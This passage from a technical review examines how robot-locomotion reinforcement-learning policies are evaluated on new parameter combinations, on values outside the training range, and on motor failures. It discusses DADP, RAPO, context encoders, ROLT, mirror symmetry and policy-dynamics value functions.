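| torso mass | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–0.75 or 1.25–1.40 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 |
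| joint damping | 0.70–1.30 | 0.40–0.60 or 1.40–1.60 | 0.80, 0.90, 1.10, 1.20 |
| actuator gear | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–0.75 or 1.25–1.40 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.05, 1.10 |

A full grid over the five parameters would need 4⁵ = 1024 training robots even with only four values of each, so Yang and colleagues choose the training robots by Latin-hypercube sampling. To pick 20 robots, this method divides each parameter's range into 20 equal slices and places the robots so that each slice contains exactly one. The 20 robots then have 20 different link lengths, 20 different link masses and so on. Many arrangements satisfy this rule, and the "maximin" version that Yang and colleagues use picks one in which the two most similar robots are as different as possible.

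Twenty robots can cover each of the five parameters well on its own, but they can't cover all the combinations. Splitting each range into a low half and a high half gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so at least 12 have no robot. For example, training might include long links, weak motors and heavy torsos, but no robot with all three.

Testing a new combination of values inside the training ranges is different from testing a value outside them, and either test can be harder. Suppose that only the mass of the whole Hopper and the gear of its motors vary, each scaled from its standard value. If we ignore joint damping and motor inertia, the robot's motion depends on the ratio of gear to mass, which determines how much acceleration a command produces. Suppose also that training happened to pair light bodies with weak motors and heavy bodies with strong ones.

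| Hopper | Mass | Gear | Gear ÷ mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| training | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| new combination | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| mass outside the range | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The new combination uses a mass and a gear that both occurred in training, but its motors are 36% weaker relative to its weight than the standard robot's. The Hopper with the unfamiliar mass is only 20% weaker by the same measure. A policy that learned one fixed way of pushing would therefore probably have more trouble with the new combination than with the unfamiliar mass.

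If training covered every combination of masses from 0.75 to 1.25 and gears from 0.80 to 1.20, the ratio of gear to mass would run from 0.64 to 1.60, and both test robots would fall within that range. The Hopper with a mass of 1.50 would move almost exactly like a training robot with a mass of 1.25 and a gear of 1.00. The range of each parameter doesn't show which combinations were missing from training, so it isn't enough to establish what a test combination measures.

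Yang and colleagues do include four "held-out compositions":

- an outer link of length 1.25 with a gear of 0.70
- an outer link of mass 1.35 with a torso mass of 0.75
- a torso mass of 1.30 with a limb mass of 0.70
- joint damping of 1.40 with a gear of 0.70.

All eight values lie outside the training range and belong to the extrapolation sets for their parameters. A failure on such a robot could come from the unfamiliar values, their combination or both. A test of the combination alone would keep both values in range, such as an outer link of 1.15 with a gear of 0.85, and exclude all robots with both long links and weak motors from training. Latin-hypercube sampling over the full ranges isn't designed to leave out such a region, so the designer would have to remove it.

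### New combinations and new values on the same robots

In *DADP*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 25 parameter sets for each of four MuJoCo robots and trained a specialist policy on each set to record data. They then tested one general policy on those 25 sets, on five new combinations within the training ranges, and on five sets outside them.

| Robot | Training ranges | Outside the range |
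|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | back-leg mass 2.99–6.69; torso length 0.336–0.951; head length 0.084–0.238; front-leg lengths 0.075–0.400 | torso length 0.20–0.24 or 1.05–1.11 |
| Walker2d | friction 1.32–2.28; torso and foot length 0.30–0.67; thigh and lower-leg length 0.27–0.51; three left-leg masses 2.99–6.69 | foot friction 1.07–1.12 or 2.48–2.52 |
| Ant | lengths of four legs 0.465–1.612 | leg lengths 0.34–0.43 or 1.65–1.90 |
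| Hopper | damping of three joints and friction 0.75–1.19 | the same parameters, 0.65–0.75 or 1.19–1.30 |

Wang and colleagues drew these combinations at random and didn't reserve any region of the box for them. But the training robots are so sparse that a new draw is usually far from all of them. HalfCheetah has at least four varying parameters, so dividing each range into quarters gives at least 256 blocks. With 25 training robots, at least 90% of those blocks are empty.

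DADP is a diffusion policy, which turns random numbers into an action by removing noise in several steps. A context encoder converts the last 16 steps of the episode into a code that shifts the random starting point. The encoder learns by helping to predict the robot's next state, but its training input comes from a different episode with the same robot. The robot's leg length helps with that prediction but its current speed in the other episode does not, so the code captures lasting properties. At the start of a test episode, padding fills the missing history, so unlike PLATO, DADP has to infer the dynamics from its own behaviour.

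Prompt-DT and Meta-DT, two of the baselines, use transformers to predict the next action from a sequence of earlier ones. Meta-DT also receives a learned encoding of the dynamics. A third baseline, CORRO, scored no higher than 80 on any of the four robots. The table shows mean returns, with standard deviations over five training runs for Prompt-DT and DADP.

| Robot | Test | Prompt-DT | Meta-DT, mean only | DADP |
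|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | training robots | 1640 ± 194 | 3857 | 3978 ± 66 |
| | new combinations | 250 ± 375 | 3174 | 3001 ± 225 |
| | outside the range | 733 ± 125 | 2776 | 3371 ± 257 |
| Walker2d | training robots | 590 ± 57 | 1304 | 3999 ± 174 |
| | new combinations | 435 ± 157 | 889 | 2834 ± 285 |
| | outside the range | 427 ± 93 | 954 | 2197 ± 173 |
| Ant | training robots | 700 ± 189 | 3045 | 3052 ± 30 |
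| | new combinations | 208 ± 126 | 3187 | 3485 ± 83 |
| | outside the range | 353 ± 138 | 1498 | 1903 ± 64 |
| Hopper | training robots | 935 ± 65 | 1140 | 1631 ± 47 |
| | new combinations | 1148 ± 150 | 1208 | 1686 ± 47 |
| | outside the range | 1048 ± 51 | 1070 | 1271 ± 48 |

On HalfCheetah, DADP and Prompt-DT scored higher outside the range than on new combinations, but Meta-DT and CORRO did not. DADP's difference is 370 points, about 2.4 standard errors, so variation between training runs probably doesn't explain it. However, each test drew only five robots, and the standard deviations don't include the variation that comes from which five were drawn.

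A more likely explanation is that the two tests change different sets of parameters. The new combinations vary the back leg, torso, head and front legs together. For the test outside the range, Wang and colleagues list only the torso length. If the other parameters stay close to ordinary values in that test, a HalfCheetah with an unusually long torso may well be easier to control than one with a heavy back leg, a short torso and long front legs, even though the second one's values are all within range.

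The robots may also differ in how fast they can run. Wang and colleagues give specialist returns for the training robots (4575 on average for HalfCheetah) but not for the MuJoCo test robots. DADP scored higher on new combinations than on its own training robots for both Ant and Hopper, so returns aren't comparable between sets of robots. The HalfCheetah result therefore doesn't show that extrapolation is easier than interpolation, or that DADP is especially good at extrapolation. Training a specialist on each of the ten test robots would show how much of the difference comes from the robots themselves.

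Comparing methods on the same robots avoids this problem, and here which method does better depends on the test. Meta-DT did slightly better than DADP on HalfCheetah's new combinations, but DADP did much better outside the range.

The two tests can be compared more fairly on Ant and Hopper, where they vary the same parameters. DADP scored 45% lower outside the range than on new combinations for Ant, and 25% lower for Hopper. Meta-DT scored 53% lower on Ant, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1184 outside the range. On these two robots, unfamiliar values were harder than unfamiliar combinations for the methods that had learned the task.

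How to interpret the Walker2d result depends on which training friction range is correct, since Wang and colleagues list it as 1.32–2.28 in one place and 1.12–2.48 in another. The test values lie at most 0.05 outside the wider range (less than 4% of its width), but 0.20 to 0.25 outside the narrower one (more than a fifth of its width). DADP's drop from 2834 to 2197 would be alarming if the wider range is correct, but unremarkable if the narrower one is. The policy also hadn't fully learned its training walkers. In a separate comparison, it reached 60% of the specialist's return on only 44% of them, compared with 96% of the training HalfCheetahs.

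### How to read a degradation curve

A single score from outside the training range depends heavily on how far outside the test lies. Jeong and colleagues also trained a robot arm to reach goals in a central region. PLATO succeeded in 60% of attempts on the training goals and 53% on goals just outside the region. At about 1.9 times the training radius, no method succeeded in more than 10% of attempts. Changing the goal alters the reward rather than the dynamics, but success can also fall in this way as mass or friction moves further outside the training range.

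A degradation curve plots the return against a parameter, from well inside the training range to well outside it, so the result does not depend on a single distance from that range. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) includes four such curves for Walker2d, one each for mass, inertia, friction and motor torque. Each parameter is scaled from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1 while the others stay at 1.0. The training range is 0.8 to 1.2, so five points of each curve are inside it and six are outside. Every point is a mean over five training runs with a 95% confidence interval.

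Their method, RAPO, trains with PPO on a collection of simulators with different parameters and gives more weight to those in which the policy does badly. Simulator $k$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is its original weight, $h_k$ is the policy's estimated future return there, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours the difficult simulators. If two simulators start with equal weights and $\beta h$ is 1.1 lower in one of them, that one ends up with three times the weight of the other. A second network makes training more pessimistic by giving extra weight to bad outcomes at each step.

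Inside the training range, RAPO's curves stay close to those of plain PPO. Outside it, PPO's performance collapses, PPO with domain randomisation declines more slowly, and RAPO declines only modestly. Plain PPO was trained on the standard robot, so every point except 1.0 is unseen for it. For the other methods, a curve that drops right at the edges of the training range, 0.8 and 1.2, suggests that the policy generalises little beyond that range.

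Averaging the scores at the outer points would hide this shape. A policy that scores 4000 at 0.7 and 1.3, 3000 at 0.6 and 1.4, and 500 at 0.5 and 1.5 has the same average as one that scores 2500 at all six points, but an engineer who expects errors of up to 30% in the robot's mass should prefer the first.

The steps on such a curve change the parameter by different percentages. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 increases a mass by 20%, while going from 1.4 to 1.5 increases it by 7%. The curve can therefore look steeper on the left because each step there is a larger percentage change. Plotting the parameter on a logarithmic axis removes this effect.

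A flat stretch in a curve can mean that the policy copes well or that the parameter no longer matters. Kim and Sreenath report friction curves that are flat from 1.0 upwards, and explain that the frictional force doesn't change there. Once a foot has enough grip not to slip, more grip makes no difference. A friction of 1.5 is outside the training range, but the dynamics are practically the same as at 1.0, so a high score there is not evidence of extrapolation. If even the weakest baseline's curve is flat over some range, the parameter is probably irrelevant there.

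RAPO's inertia curve also has a kink, with a higher return at 0.5 than at 0.6. Kim and Sreenath attribute it to the extra weight on difficult simulators, but both values lie outside the training range, so any such effect can only be indirect. Their inertia test is also somewhat artificial, because on a real robot inertia usually changes along with mass or shape. Yang and colleagues recompute inertia whenever they change either.

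One-parameter curves don't cover combinations. A walker that copes with a mass of 1.3 or a torque of 0.7 alone may still fail with both. Kim and Sreenath tested a combined change in a second task, in which a quadrotor carries a load on a cable. They trained with loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m, then tested with a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and twice the range of random disturbances. RAPO's tracking error rose from 7.6 to 9.4 cm, and it never crashed in 20 episodes. PPO's error rose from 7.5 to 18.2 cm, and it crashed in 40% of episodes. The error counts only successful episodes, so it understates how badly PPO did. Because the load, cable and disturbances all changed at once, the test can't show which of them caused the crashes.

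### Context encoders beyond the training range

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* uses an encoder that turns the last 50 steps of motion into a code of three to five numbers. Training pulls together the codes of robots with the same dynamics and pushes apart those of robots with different dynamics. The paper claims that if similar robots get similar codes, the codes might continue in an orderly way beyond the training range, and the policy might then adapt to robots it has never controlled.

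The main evidence is two plots of the codes, one for Walker2d with different masses and one for Ant with different damping. In both, the codes form a smooth arc, and the codes of robots outside the training range continue it. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while keeping close neighbours together. It doesn't reliably preserve long distances, so the plots can show that the codes are in the right order but not how far the new codes lie from the old ones. They also don't show whether the policy behaves sensibly when given the new codes.

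Returns are a better test. The comparison includes RMA, a common method that first trains a policy with access to the true parameters, then trains an encoder to replace them. The figures are means over five runs.

| Method | Hopper mass ×0.5 | ×1.0 | ×2.0 | Walker2d damping ×0.3 | ×1.0 | ×2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with domain randomisation | 778 | 3011 | 809 | 4734 | 4696 | 4651 |
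| RMA, true parameters | 625 | 2545 | 2747 | 3667 | 3389 | 4237 |
| RMA, encoder | 3092 | 3102 | 563 | 4117 | 4139 | 4096 |
| new encoder | 3154 | 3434 | 1349 | 5342 | 5320 | 5349 |

On Walker2d, the performance of both the new method and SAC with domain randomisation, which has no encoder, stays almost constant from 0.3 to 2.2 times the normal damping. Damping hardly affects this robot, so the result is little evidence of the encoder's ability to extrapolate.

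On Hopper, the new method lost 61% of its return at double mass, though it still did better than the other encoder. The RMA policy with the true parameters scored 2747 at double mass. It scored only 625 at half mass, but its result at double mass shows that a Hopper of twice the normal weight can move well. The robot's limits therefore don't fully explain why the new encoder and its policy didn't achieve this.

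It is also unclear whether double mass was really outside the training range. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* describes only the normal mass as familiar in this test, yet lists a training range from 0.5 to 2.0. If that range applies, double mass lies on its edge but could still be a rare combination. The study counts eight randomised parameters for Hopper, including four masses, which suggests that each body part has its own factor. If these factors were drawn independently, only about one training robot in 1300 would have all four masses above 1.75. A Hopper with every part doubled would then be very different from nearly all the training robots, even though each mass would be at the edge of the range.

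An encoder trained with varying mass and fixed damping still put robots with different damping in the right order, which supports a weaker version of the claim. The researchers suggest that extra mass and extra damping both resist motion, so the encoder can relate the effects of unfamiliar damping to those it learned from varying mass. They also found that the codes are too compressed to represent the new differences if the parameters varied in training affect motion much less than the new one does.

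PLATO assumes that robots outside the training range have codes further from the centre than the training robots do. Jeong and colleagues measured these distances directly with their own encoder. In two tasks with new goals or speeds, the codes outside the training range were on average about 20% further from the centre, as expected. For Walker2d robots with masses outside the range, they were on average 13% closer. This may be partly because the encoder's final step keeps every code within fixed bounds.

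Distance also failed to predict difficulty. For Hopper's friction, the rank correlation between a code's distance from the centre and the shortfall of an ordinary policy was 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the disagreement among PLATO's ten prediction models. Disagreement therefore gives engineers a better warning than distance when a robot is too unfamiliar.

Better codes don't necessarily produce a better policy either. Wang and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify the training walker from its code. Taking the encoder's training input from another episode raised accuracy from 27.9% to 99.3%, but the return on new combinations rose only from 1617 to 1813 when the policy received the code as an ordinary input. Using the same code only to shift the starting noise gave 1908. DADP, which also makes the code part of what the network learns to predict, reached 3015. A diffusion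 policy with the recent history but no separate encoder scored 2852, so the encoder added little on Walker2d. It helped more on HalfCheetah, where the policy without an encoder scored 2496 and DADP scored 3055.

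## Disabled joints and damaged legs as discrete tests

Motor failures have no numerical range to extend, so researchers usually disable some joints or legs during training and different ones during testing. Clavera, Nagabandi and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test on two MuJoCo robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, in *Learning to Adapt*.

### Free, locked and missing joints

In each HalfCheetah training episode, the researchers disabled one randomly chosen joint. The controller still output six torques, but the one for that joint had no effect. The joint kept its hinge and weight, so it swung freely, and the robot could still use that part of its leg to move forward. On the Ant, they crippled a whole leg by immobilising and shrinking it.

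Later studies model damage in other ways, which change the dynamics differently. A knee without torque folds under the robot's weight, a locked knee keeps the leg stiff, and removing the leg makes the body lighter. *PolyMorph* (2026) describes a policy trained on many robot bodies, some with legs removed, then tested on a real four-legged robot that had to walk on three. The fourth leg stayed attached with its joints locked, so the robot carried mass and inertia that the three-legged training bodies lacked. The robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 20 of 20 for robots with four working legs. With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%.

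### A model that corrects itself during the episode

Clavera and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the robot's next state and used a planner to choose actions from those predictions. Training prepares the network to correct itself from a few recent transitions. It first adjusts its weights $\theta$ with one step on the last $M$ transitions:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1}\log p_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m,a_m)$$

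Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next state, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Training then scores the adjusted network on the next $K$ transitions and changes the original weights to improve that score. The original weights only have to be a good starting point for the correction, even if they don't predict well themselves. $M$ and $K$ were both 32 for HalfCheetah. For Ant, $M$ was 16 and $K$ was 10.

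In a test episode, the network repeats this correction at every step, always starting from the original weights. For HalfCheetah, the planner then generates 2500 random sequences of 15 actions, predicts where each would lead, and carries out only the first action of the best one. A second version of the method uses a recurrent network, whose weights stay fixed.

The weights of the first version change during the test, but the correction uses only transitions from the current episode. It therefore serves the same purpose as a context encoder, and the test still counts as zero-shot. Nothing carries over between episodes, and Nagabandi and Clavera (2019) point out in *Robots that learn to adapt* that a robot facing the same new conditions many times does no better than it did the first time.

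Clavera and colleagues tested three situations on each robot: a failure seen in training, a failure of a joint or leg that had always worked in training, and a change partway through the episode. They scaled the results so that 0 is the score of the worst method, an ordinary policy trained on the same small amount of data. A score of 1 matches a specialist model that trained on the test condition with unlimited data but could not adapt. On the unseen joint and leg failures, the adaptive methods outperformed earlier methods. The gradient version did particularly well on the Ant.

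When the failure began mid-episode, the adaptive approach matched or beat the specialist model. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a fixed model has to describe the robot before and after the failure with the same weights. A score of 1 is therefore no ceiling. Specialist policies, trained on each test condition with about a day's worth of experience, show how much room was left:

| Test condition | Specialist policy's score |
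|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, unseen joint | 2.8 |
| HalfCheetah, disabled joint changes mid-episode | 5.2 |
| Ant, unseen leg | 1.1 |
| Ant, leg fails mid-episode | 1.4 |

A method that only matched the specialist model would have closed about a fifth of the performance gap between the worst method and the specialist policy on the HalfCheetah whose disabled joint changes, and nearly all of that gap on the Ant with an unseen damaged leg.

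A mid-episode failure also breaks the assumption that the context stays fixed for a whole episode. It tests both how quickly the controller responds to the change and whether it can cope with the result. Nagabandi and Clavera describe an Ant test in which the leg that failed midway had never failed in training, so a poor result could have come from a slow response or from an inability to cope with the new failure.

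Nagabandi and Clavera also tested a small, real six-legged robot after training that varied only the terrain. Removing one of its legs was a new kind of change, whereas the Ant test applied a familiar kind of damage to a different leg. The adaptive controller kept the robot from drifting off course. They left open how to predict which changes such a controller can adapt to.

### One limping leg in training, three in the test

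Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with either four healthy legs or a limp in the front right leg, which they produced by locking the calf joint. They tested it with limps in the other legs instead. The robot had 20 seconds to walk at a commanded 0.75 metres per second, so it would cover 15 metres if it followed the command exactly.

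Their network, ROLT, is a transformer that processes each leg as a separate unit, with the same weights for all legs. Each unit receives the last ten steps of its leg's positions, velocities and commands. The robot's previous action can be used to identify which leg each unit belongs to. Guo and Gao compared ROLT with the encoder-based method RMA and with ROAM, which switches between behaviours trained separately for each condition.

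ROLT kept walking with limps it had never trained on. RMA quickly fell in two of the three tests, and ROAM failed in all three. A variant of ROLT that gave each leg a fixed, learned label did almost as badly as RMA. Guo and Gao argue that the labels let the network learn a separate behaviour for each leg, so experience with one leg didn't help the others.

They then tested a six-legged robot with disabled motors. Training used healthy robots and robots with a disabled motor in the front right thigh, middle right thigh or middle left calf. For the test, they disabled each of the other nine thigh and calf motors in turn. The table gives mean distances in metres, grouped by whether the failure is a mirror image of one from training.

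| Dead motor in the test | Mirror image in training? | RMA | ROAM | ROLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| front left thigh | yes | 2.6 | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| middle left thigh | yes | 13.8 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| middle right calf | yes | 13.4 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
| front left calf | no | 1.8 | 1.8 | 14.3 |
| front right calf | no | 5.5 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| hind left thigh | no | 2.4 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| hind right thigh | no | 4.0 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
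| hind left calf | no | 4.4 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| hind right calf | no | 4.3 | 3.3 | 13.9 |

ROLT stayed up for the full 20 seconds in all nine tests. RMA fell in seven of them, ROAM in six and the variant with leg labels in four.

Part of ROLT's success may come from a gait that tolerates the loss of any one motor, since a six-legged robot has more legs than it needs to walk. Guo and Gao observed that the other methods often settled on a tripod gait, in which three legs carry the body at a time, while ROLT learned an irregular gait with more ground contacts per stride. They also saw ROLT change the timing of the robot's leg movements after new damage, which suggests some adaptation as well.

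A real Unitree Go1 was tested with the motors of one leg weakened and a string limiting the calf of a hind leg. The policy had trained in simulation with only the front right leg limping. The robot walked 2.8 metres in 10 seconds with ROLT and didn't move with RMA.

### From healthy to degraded robots, and back

All of these tests moved the damage to a new place. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) also tested damage that appears only in the test or only in training. The experiments simulated a Go1 in MuJoCo and multiplied the maximum torque of individual motors by a factor between 0 (dead) and 1 (healthy).

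In the healthy regime, all twelve motors work normally. The degraded regime weakens two motors at a time. Of the 66 possible pairs, 44 were for training and 22 for testing. In training under this regime, the two motors keep between 5% and 20% of their torque in 50% of episodes and produce no torque in 20%. The remaining 30% of episodes use a healthy robot.

You et al. trained five kinds of network in each regime and tested them in both without retraining. The table compares a plain network, which receives all the observations at once, with Hodge-F, whose structure follows the robot's joints, legs and torso. Survival is the share of episodes without a fall, and velocity error is the typical difference between the commanded and actual velocity. All figures are means over three training runs.

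| Training → test | Plain: return | survival | velocity error | Hodge-F: return | survival | velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy → healthy | 33.9 | 100% | 0.052 | 32.6 | 100% | 0.056 |
| healthy → degraded | 16.9 | 69% | 0.205 | 15.6 | 60% | 0.207 |
| degraded → degraded | 20.0 | 88% | 0.324 | 22.4 | 94% | 0.252 |
| degraded → healthy | 24.9 | 100% | 0.306 | 27.2 | 100% | 0.220 |

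The five networks survived only 57% to 70% of episodes on degraded robots after being trained on healthy robots, but all five survived every episode on healthy robots after being trained on degraded ones.

Much of this difference has little to do with generalisation. A healthy motor can produce any torque a weakened one can, so a healthy robot could in principle copy anything a degraded robot does, but not the other way round. The degraded training regime also includes healthy robots in 30% of its episodes, so the healthy robot is not a held-out context for those policies, whereas policies from the healthy regime had never controlled a robot with weakened motors.

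A robot can also survive without walking. The plain network's velocity error on healthy robots was about six times as high after degraded training as after healthy training. Three of the other networks had nearly the same error, between 0.307 and 0.311. The four networks may agree this closely because their robots barely moved, since the error of a robot that stands still depends only on the command. If so, these policies resemble the Hopper that only balances on the spot, and their perfect survival is weak evidence that they can walk. Hodge-F followed commands better, though its results varied between runs.

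For the plain network, moving from healthy to degraded robots is harder when measured by the generalisation gap, but the reverse is harder when measured against specialists. Its return falls by 17.0 from healthy to degraded robots. In the other direction, it rises by 4.9 from its level on the degraded test pairs. But compared with a network trained in the test regime, the healthy-trained network scores only 3.1 points lower on degraded robots, while the degraded-trained one scores 9.0 lower on healthy robots. For Hodge-F, these losses are 6.8 and 5.4.

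Swapping the training and test regimes therefore changes what the experiment measures. Testing policies trained on healthy robots on degraded ones measures how well ordinary walking carries over to damage. The reverse test mostly measures how much walking performance the policy lost in learning to stay upright.

### When the unseen leg is a mirror image

The left and right legs of most walking robots are mirror images. *Morphological symmetries in robotics* (Ordoñez Apraez, Turrisi et al., 2024) shows that mirrored states of such a robot have equivalent dynamics, and that the best responses to them are mirror images of each other. For example, someone who trips on the right foot should react as they would after tripping on the left, with the sides exchanged.

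The same holds for damage. Let $g$ stand for exchanging left and right, so that if $c$ is a robot with a dead front right leg, $gc$ is one with a dead front left leg. Then

$$T_{gc}(gs'\mid gs,\,ga) = T_c(s'\mid s,a)$$

This extends to damaged robots the condition that *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses to define a symmetric decision process. The definition also requires the reward and the starting states to be symmetric. If they are, and the policy is symmetric too, so that mirrored observations always produce mirrored actions ($\pi(gs) = g\pi(s)$), then its expected return is the same with a dead left leg as with a dead right leg. Testing the policy on the mirror image of a failure seen in training therefore gives the same expected return as in training.

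A policy that handles a failure on one side of the robot can also handle the mirrored failure. An engineer swaps left and right in the observations before feeding them to the policy, then swaps left and right in the resulting action. This turns a policy for a broken right leg into one for a broken left leg, with no further training and exactly the same performance.

Without this trick, an ordinary network doesn't automatically benefit from symmetry. Su and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to stand up and push open doors that opened to one side only, then tested it on doors of both kinds. A plain PPO network succeeded in 43.4% of episodes, almost all of them with the kind of door it had trained on. If the two kinds were equally common, it opened about 87% of the familiar doors and almost none of the others. A network with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded in 65.7% of episodes, with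 nearly equal success on both kinds.

The six-legged robot shows the same effect with damage. Training had included a dead front right thigh, yet RMA and ROAM both fell within four seconds, on average, when the front left thigh was dead. ROAM walked 15.2 metres with a dead front right calf but only 1.8 metres with a dead front left one, although the two failures are mirror images. Testing only one side is therefore risky unless the policy is known to be symmetric. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) evaluates failures of the left front leg, the left hind leg and both hind legs as representative cases. A policy could pass all three tests and still fall when only a right leg fails.

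ROLT's success probably owes a lot to its built-in structure. Sharing weights between legs goes further than left-right symmetry, since what the network learns from a disabled calf joint on a middle leg can also apply to one on a hind leg. Guo and Gao designed it for this purpose, so the result is good evidence for their design but weaker evidence that training on a few failures teaches a policy to handle damage in general. Training also included both a thigh failure and a calf failure, so every test failure was of a type already seen in training, but in a new location.

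The type of joint that fails can greatly affect performance. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topology*, trained policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 in which any of the twelve motors could fail. A plain PPO policy averaged a return of 10.2 with a dead thigh motor, 4.8 with a dead hip motor and 2.2 with a dead calf motor. All of these failures had occurred in training, so the differences reflect how hard each one is to control. This suggests that holding out every calf motor could be a much harder test than holding out one calf motor and training on the other three.

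Wei and colleagues also point out that the training set as a whole can be symmetric even though each damaged robot is asymmetric. If left and right motors fail equally often, swapping left and right leaves the overall task unchanged. Training with a limp only in the front right leg breaks this symmetry, and the policy is then not rewarded during training for being able to handle a limp on the left.

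Real robots are only approximately symmetric. Su and colleagues mention uneven mass and differences between motors, so a left-leg failure on hardware is slightly new even for a perfectly symmetric policy.

### How few distinct failures a robot has

If mirror images count as one, most robots have few single failures to divide between training and test.

| Robot and type of damage | Possible failures | Distinct after mirroring |
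|---|---|---|
| Ant, one leg | 4 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah, one joint | 6 | 6 |
| four-legged robot, one of 12 motors | 12 | 6 |
| six-legged robot, one thigh or calf motor | 12 | 6 |
| four-legged robot, two of 12 motors | 66 | 36 |

The HalfCheetah has no left and right legs, so all six of its failures are distinct. For the Ant, however, the Farama Foundation lists four legs of 145.91 grams each, with the same two hinges. A designer who trains on three damaged legs and holds out the fourth therefore always has the mirror image of the test failure in the training set. Holding out both front legs avoids this, though an Ant with a broken front leg could still turn around and walk like one with a broken back leg. Some four-legged robots have a similar front-to-back symmetry, including the Mini Cheetah, for which Ordoñez Apraez and colleagues count eight equivalent versions of every state. Reflecting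 such a robot front to back turns forward walking into backward walking, so this symmetry matters mainly for policies that do both.

Testing on only a few distinct failures limits what a good result can establish. If a policy passes all $k$ independent tests, and the failures tested are drawn at random from a large set of possible ones, the 95% lower bound on the share of that set it can handle is $0.05^{1/k}$. This is 72% for nine tests, 37% for three and only 5% for one. ROLT's nine tests on the six-legged robot count as only three new failures, because three of the nine are mirror images of training failures and the other six form three mirrored pairs. Running more episodes measures performance on those three failures more precisely but adds no new ones.

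The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Training covered three of the robot's six distinct thigh and calf failures and the test covered the other three, so no case of a single dead thigh or calf motor on that robot was left untested. The small number of cases becomes a problem when someone uses the result to predict how the robot would perform with two dead motors or a bent leg.

A designer can get more tests from single failures by holding out a different one in each training run, which takes six runs on HalfCheetah. The designer can also create more contexts, for example by combining disabled joints with scaled masses or by varying the length of each leg.

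The pairs of motors in You et al. are another option, but mirror images can again end up on both sides of the split. Six of the 66 pairs consist of a motor and its own mirror partner, and the other 60 form 30 mirrored couples. If the 22 test pairs were drawn at random, about 13 or 14 of them would have their mirror image among the training pairs. The individual motors would almost certainly all have failed in training too, so the split tests held-out combinations. Keeping both members of each couple on the same side would prevent any test pair from having its mirror image in training, without reducing the number of pairs.

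## Wind directions and leg lengths on the same robot

It is hard to tell whether holding out part of a range or holding out separate configurations makes the harder test, because studies of the two usually also differ in their robots, methods and scores. *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds of split on MuJoCo's Ant with a single method. In Ant-wind, a constant wind pushes the robot in a direction that changes between episodes. In Ant-legs, the lengths of the robot's leg segments vary.

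Two other tasks, Swimmer and Spaceship, also have continuous splits. In Swimmer, the direction of the current varies. In Spaceship, which the researchers designed themselves, an electrically charged ship has to leave a room through a door while two fixed charges pull or push it off course. For Ant-wind, Swimmer and Spaceship, the researchers also published cross-evaluation tables, which list the return of policies trained in one condition and tested in another. Readers can use these tables to check how much adaptation the tests required.

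### Choosing a policy after at most four transitions

An ordinary value function predicts the return that one policy will get from a given state. The policy-dynamics value function (PD-VF) of Raileanu and colleagues also takes as input a code for the policy and a code for the dynamics, so it can predict how well any policy in a family would do under any dynamics in a family.

The researchers first use PPO to train five specialist policies for each of the 15 training conditions, 75 in total. The five start from different random weights, and each trains for three million steps. Each policy then runs in every training condition, including those it never trained in. The researchers also record data from copies of the policies saved earlier in training, so the dataset includes poor behaviour as well as good.

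Two encoders then learn from these recordings. The dynamics encoder is a context encoder that turns a few transitions into a code $z_d$ that helps predict the next state. The policy encoder turns the states and actions of a whole episode into a code $z_\pi$. A policy decoder is trained to reproduce, from this code, the action the policy would take in any given state. Both codes are unit vectors.

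Finally, a network learns to predict the return from the starting state $s_0$ and the two codes:

$$\hat{G} = z_\pi^{\top} A(s_0, z_d)\, z_\pi$$

The network outputs the matrix $A$. The code of length 1 with the highest predicted return is $A$'s top singular vector, which a standard calculation finds without running any policy. Policies chosen this way may behave unlike any in the recordings, so Raileanu and colleagues run them in the training conditions, add the results to the data and train again, up to 20 times.

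In a test episode, one of the specialists first controls the robot for one step in Spaceship and Swimmer, two in Ant-wind and four in Ant-legs. The encoder computes $z_d$ from these transitions, the formula gives the best $z_\pi$, and the decoder controls the robot until the episode ends. No weights change, so this is a zero-shot test. The method chooses a policy only once per episode, so it can't correct an early error in its wind estimate.

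The quadratic formula makes it easy to choose a policy but has two side effects. First, it can't predict negative returns, although some policies in Ant-wind have returns as low as −336. This matters little because the method needs to find the best policy rather than score the worst ones. Second, it gives $z_\pi$ and $-z_\pi$ the same prediction, although the decoder may turn them into very different policies. The extra training rounds may reduce this problem by exposing the decoder to more of the states that the chosen policies reach.

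### An arc of five held-out directions

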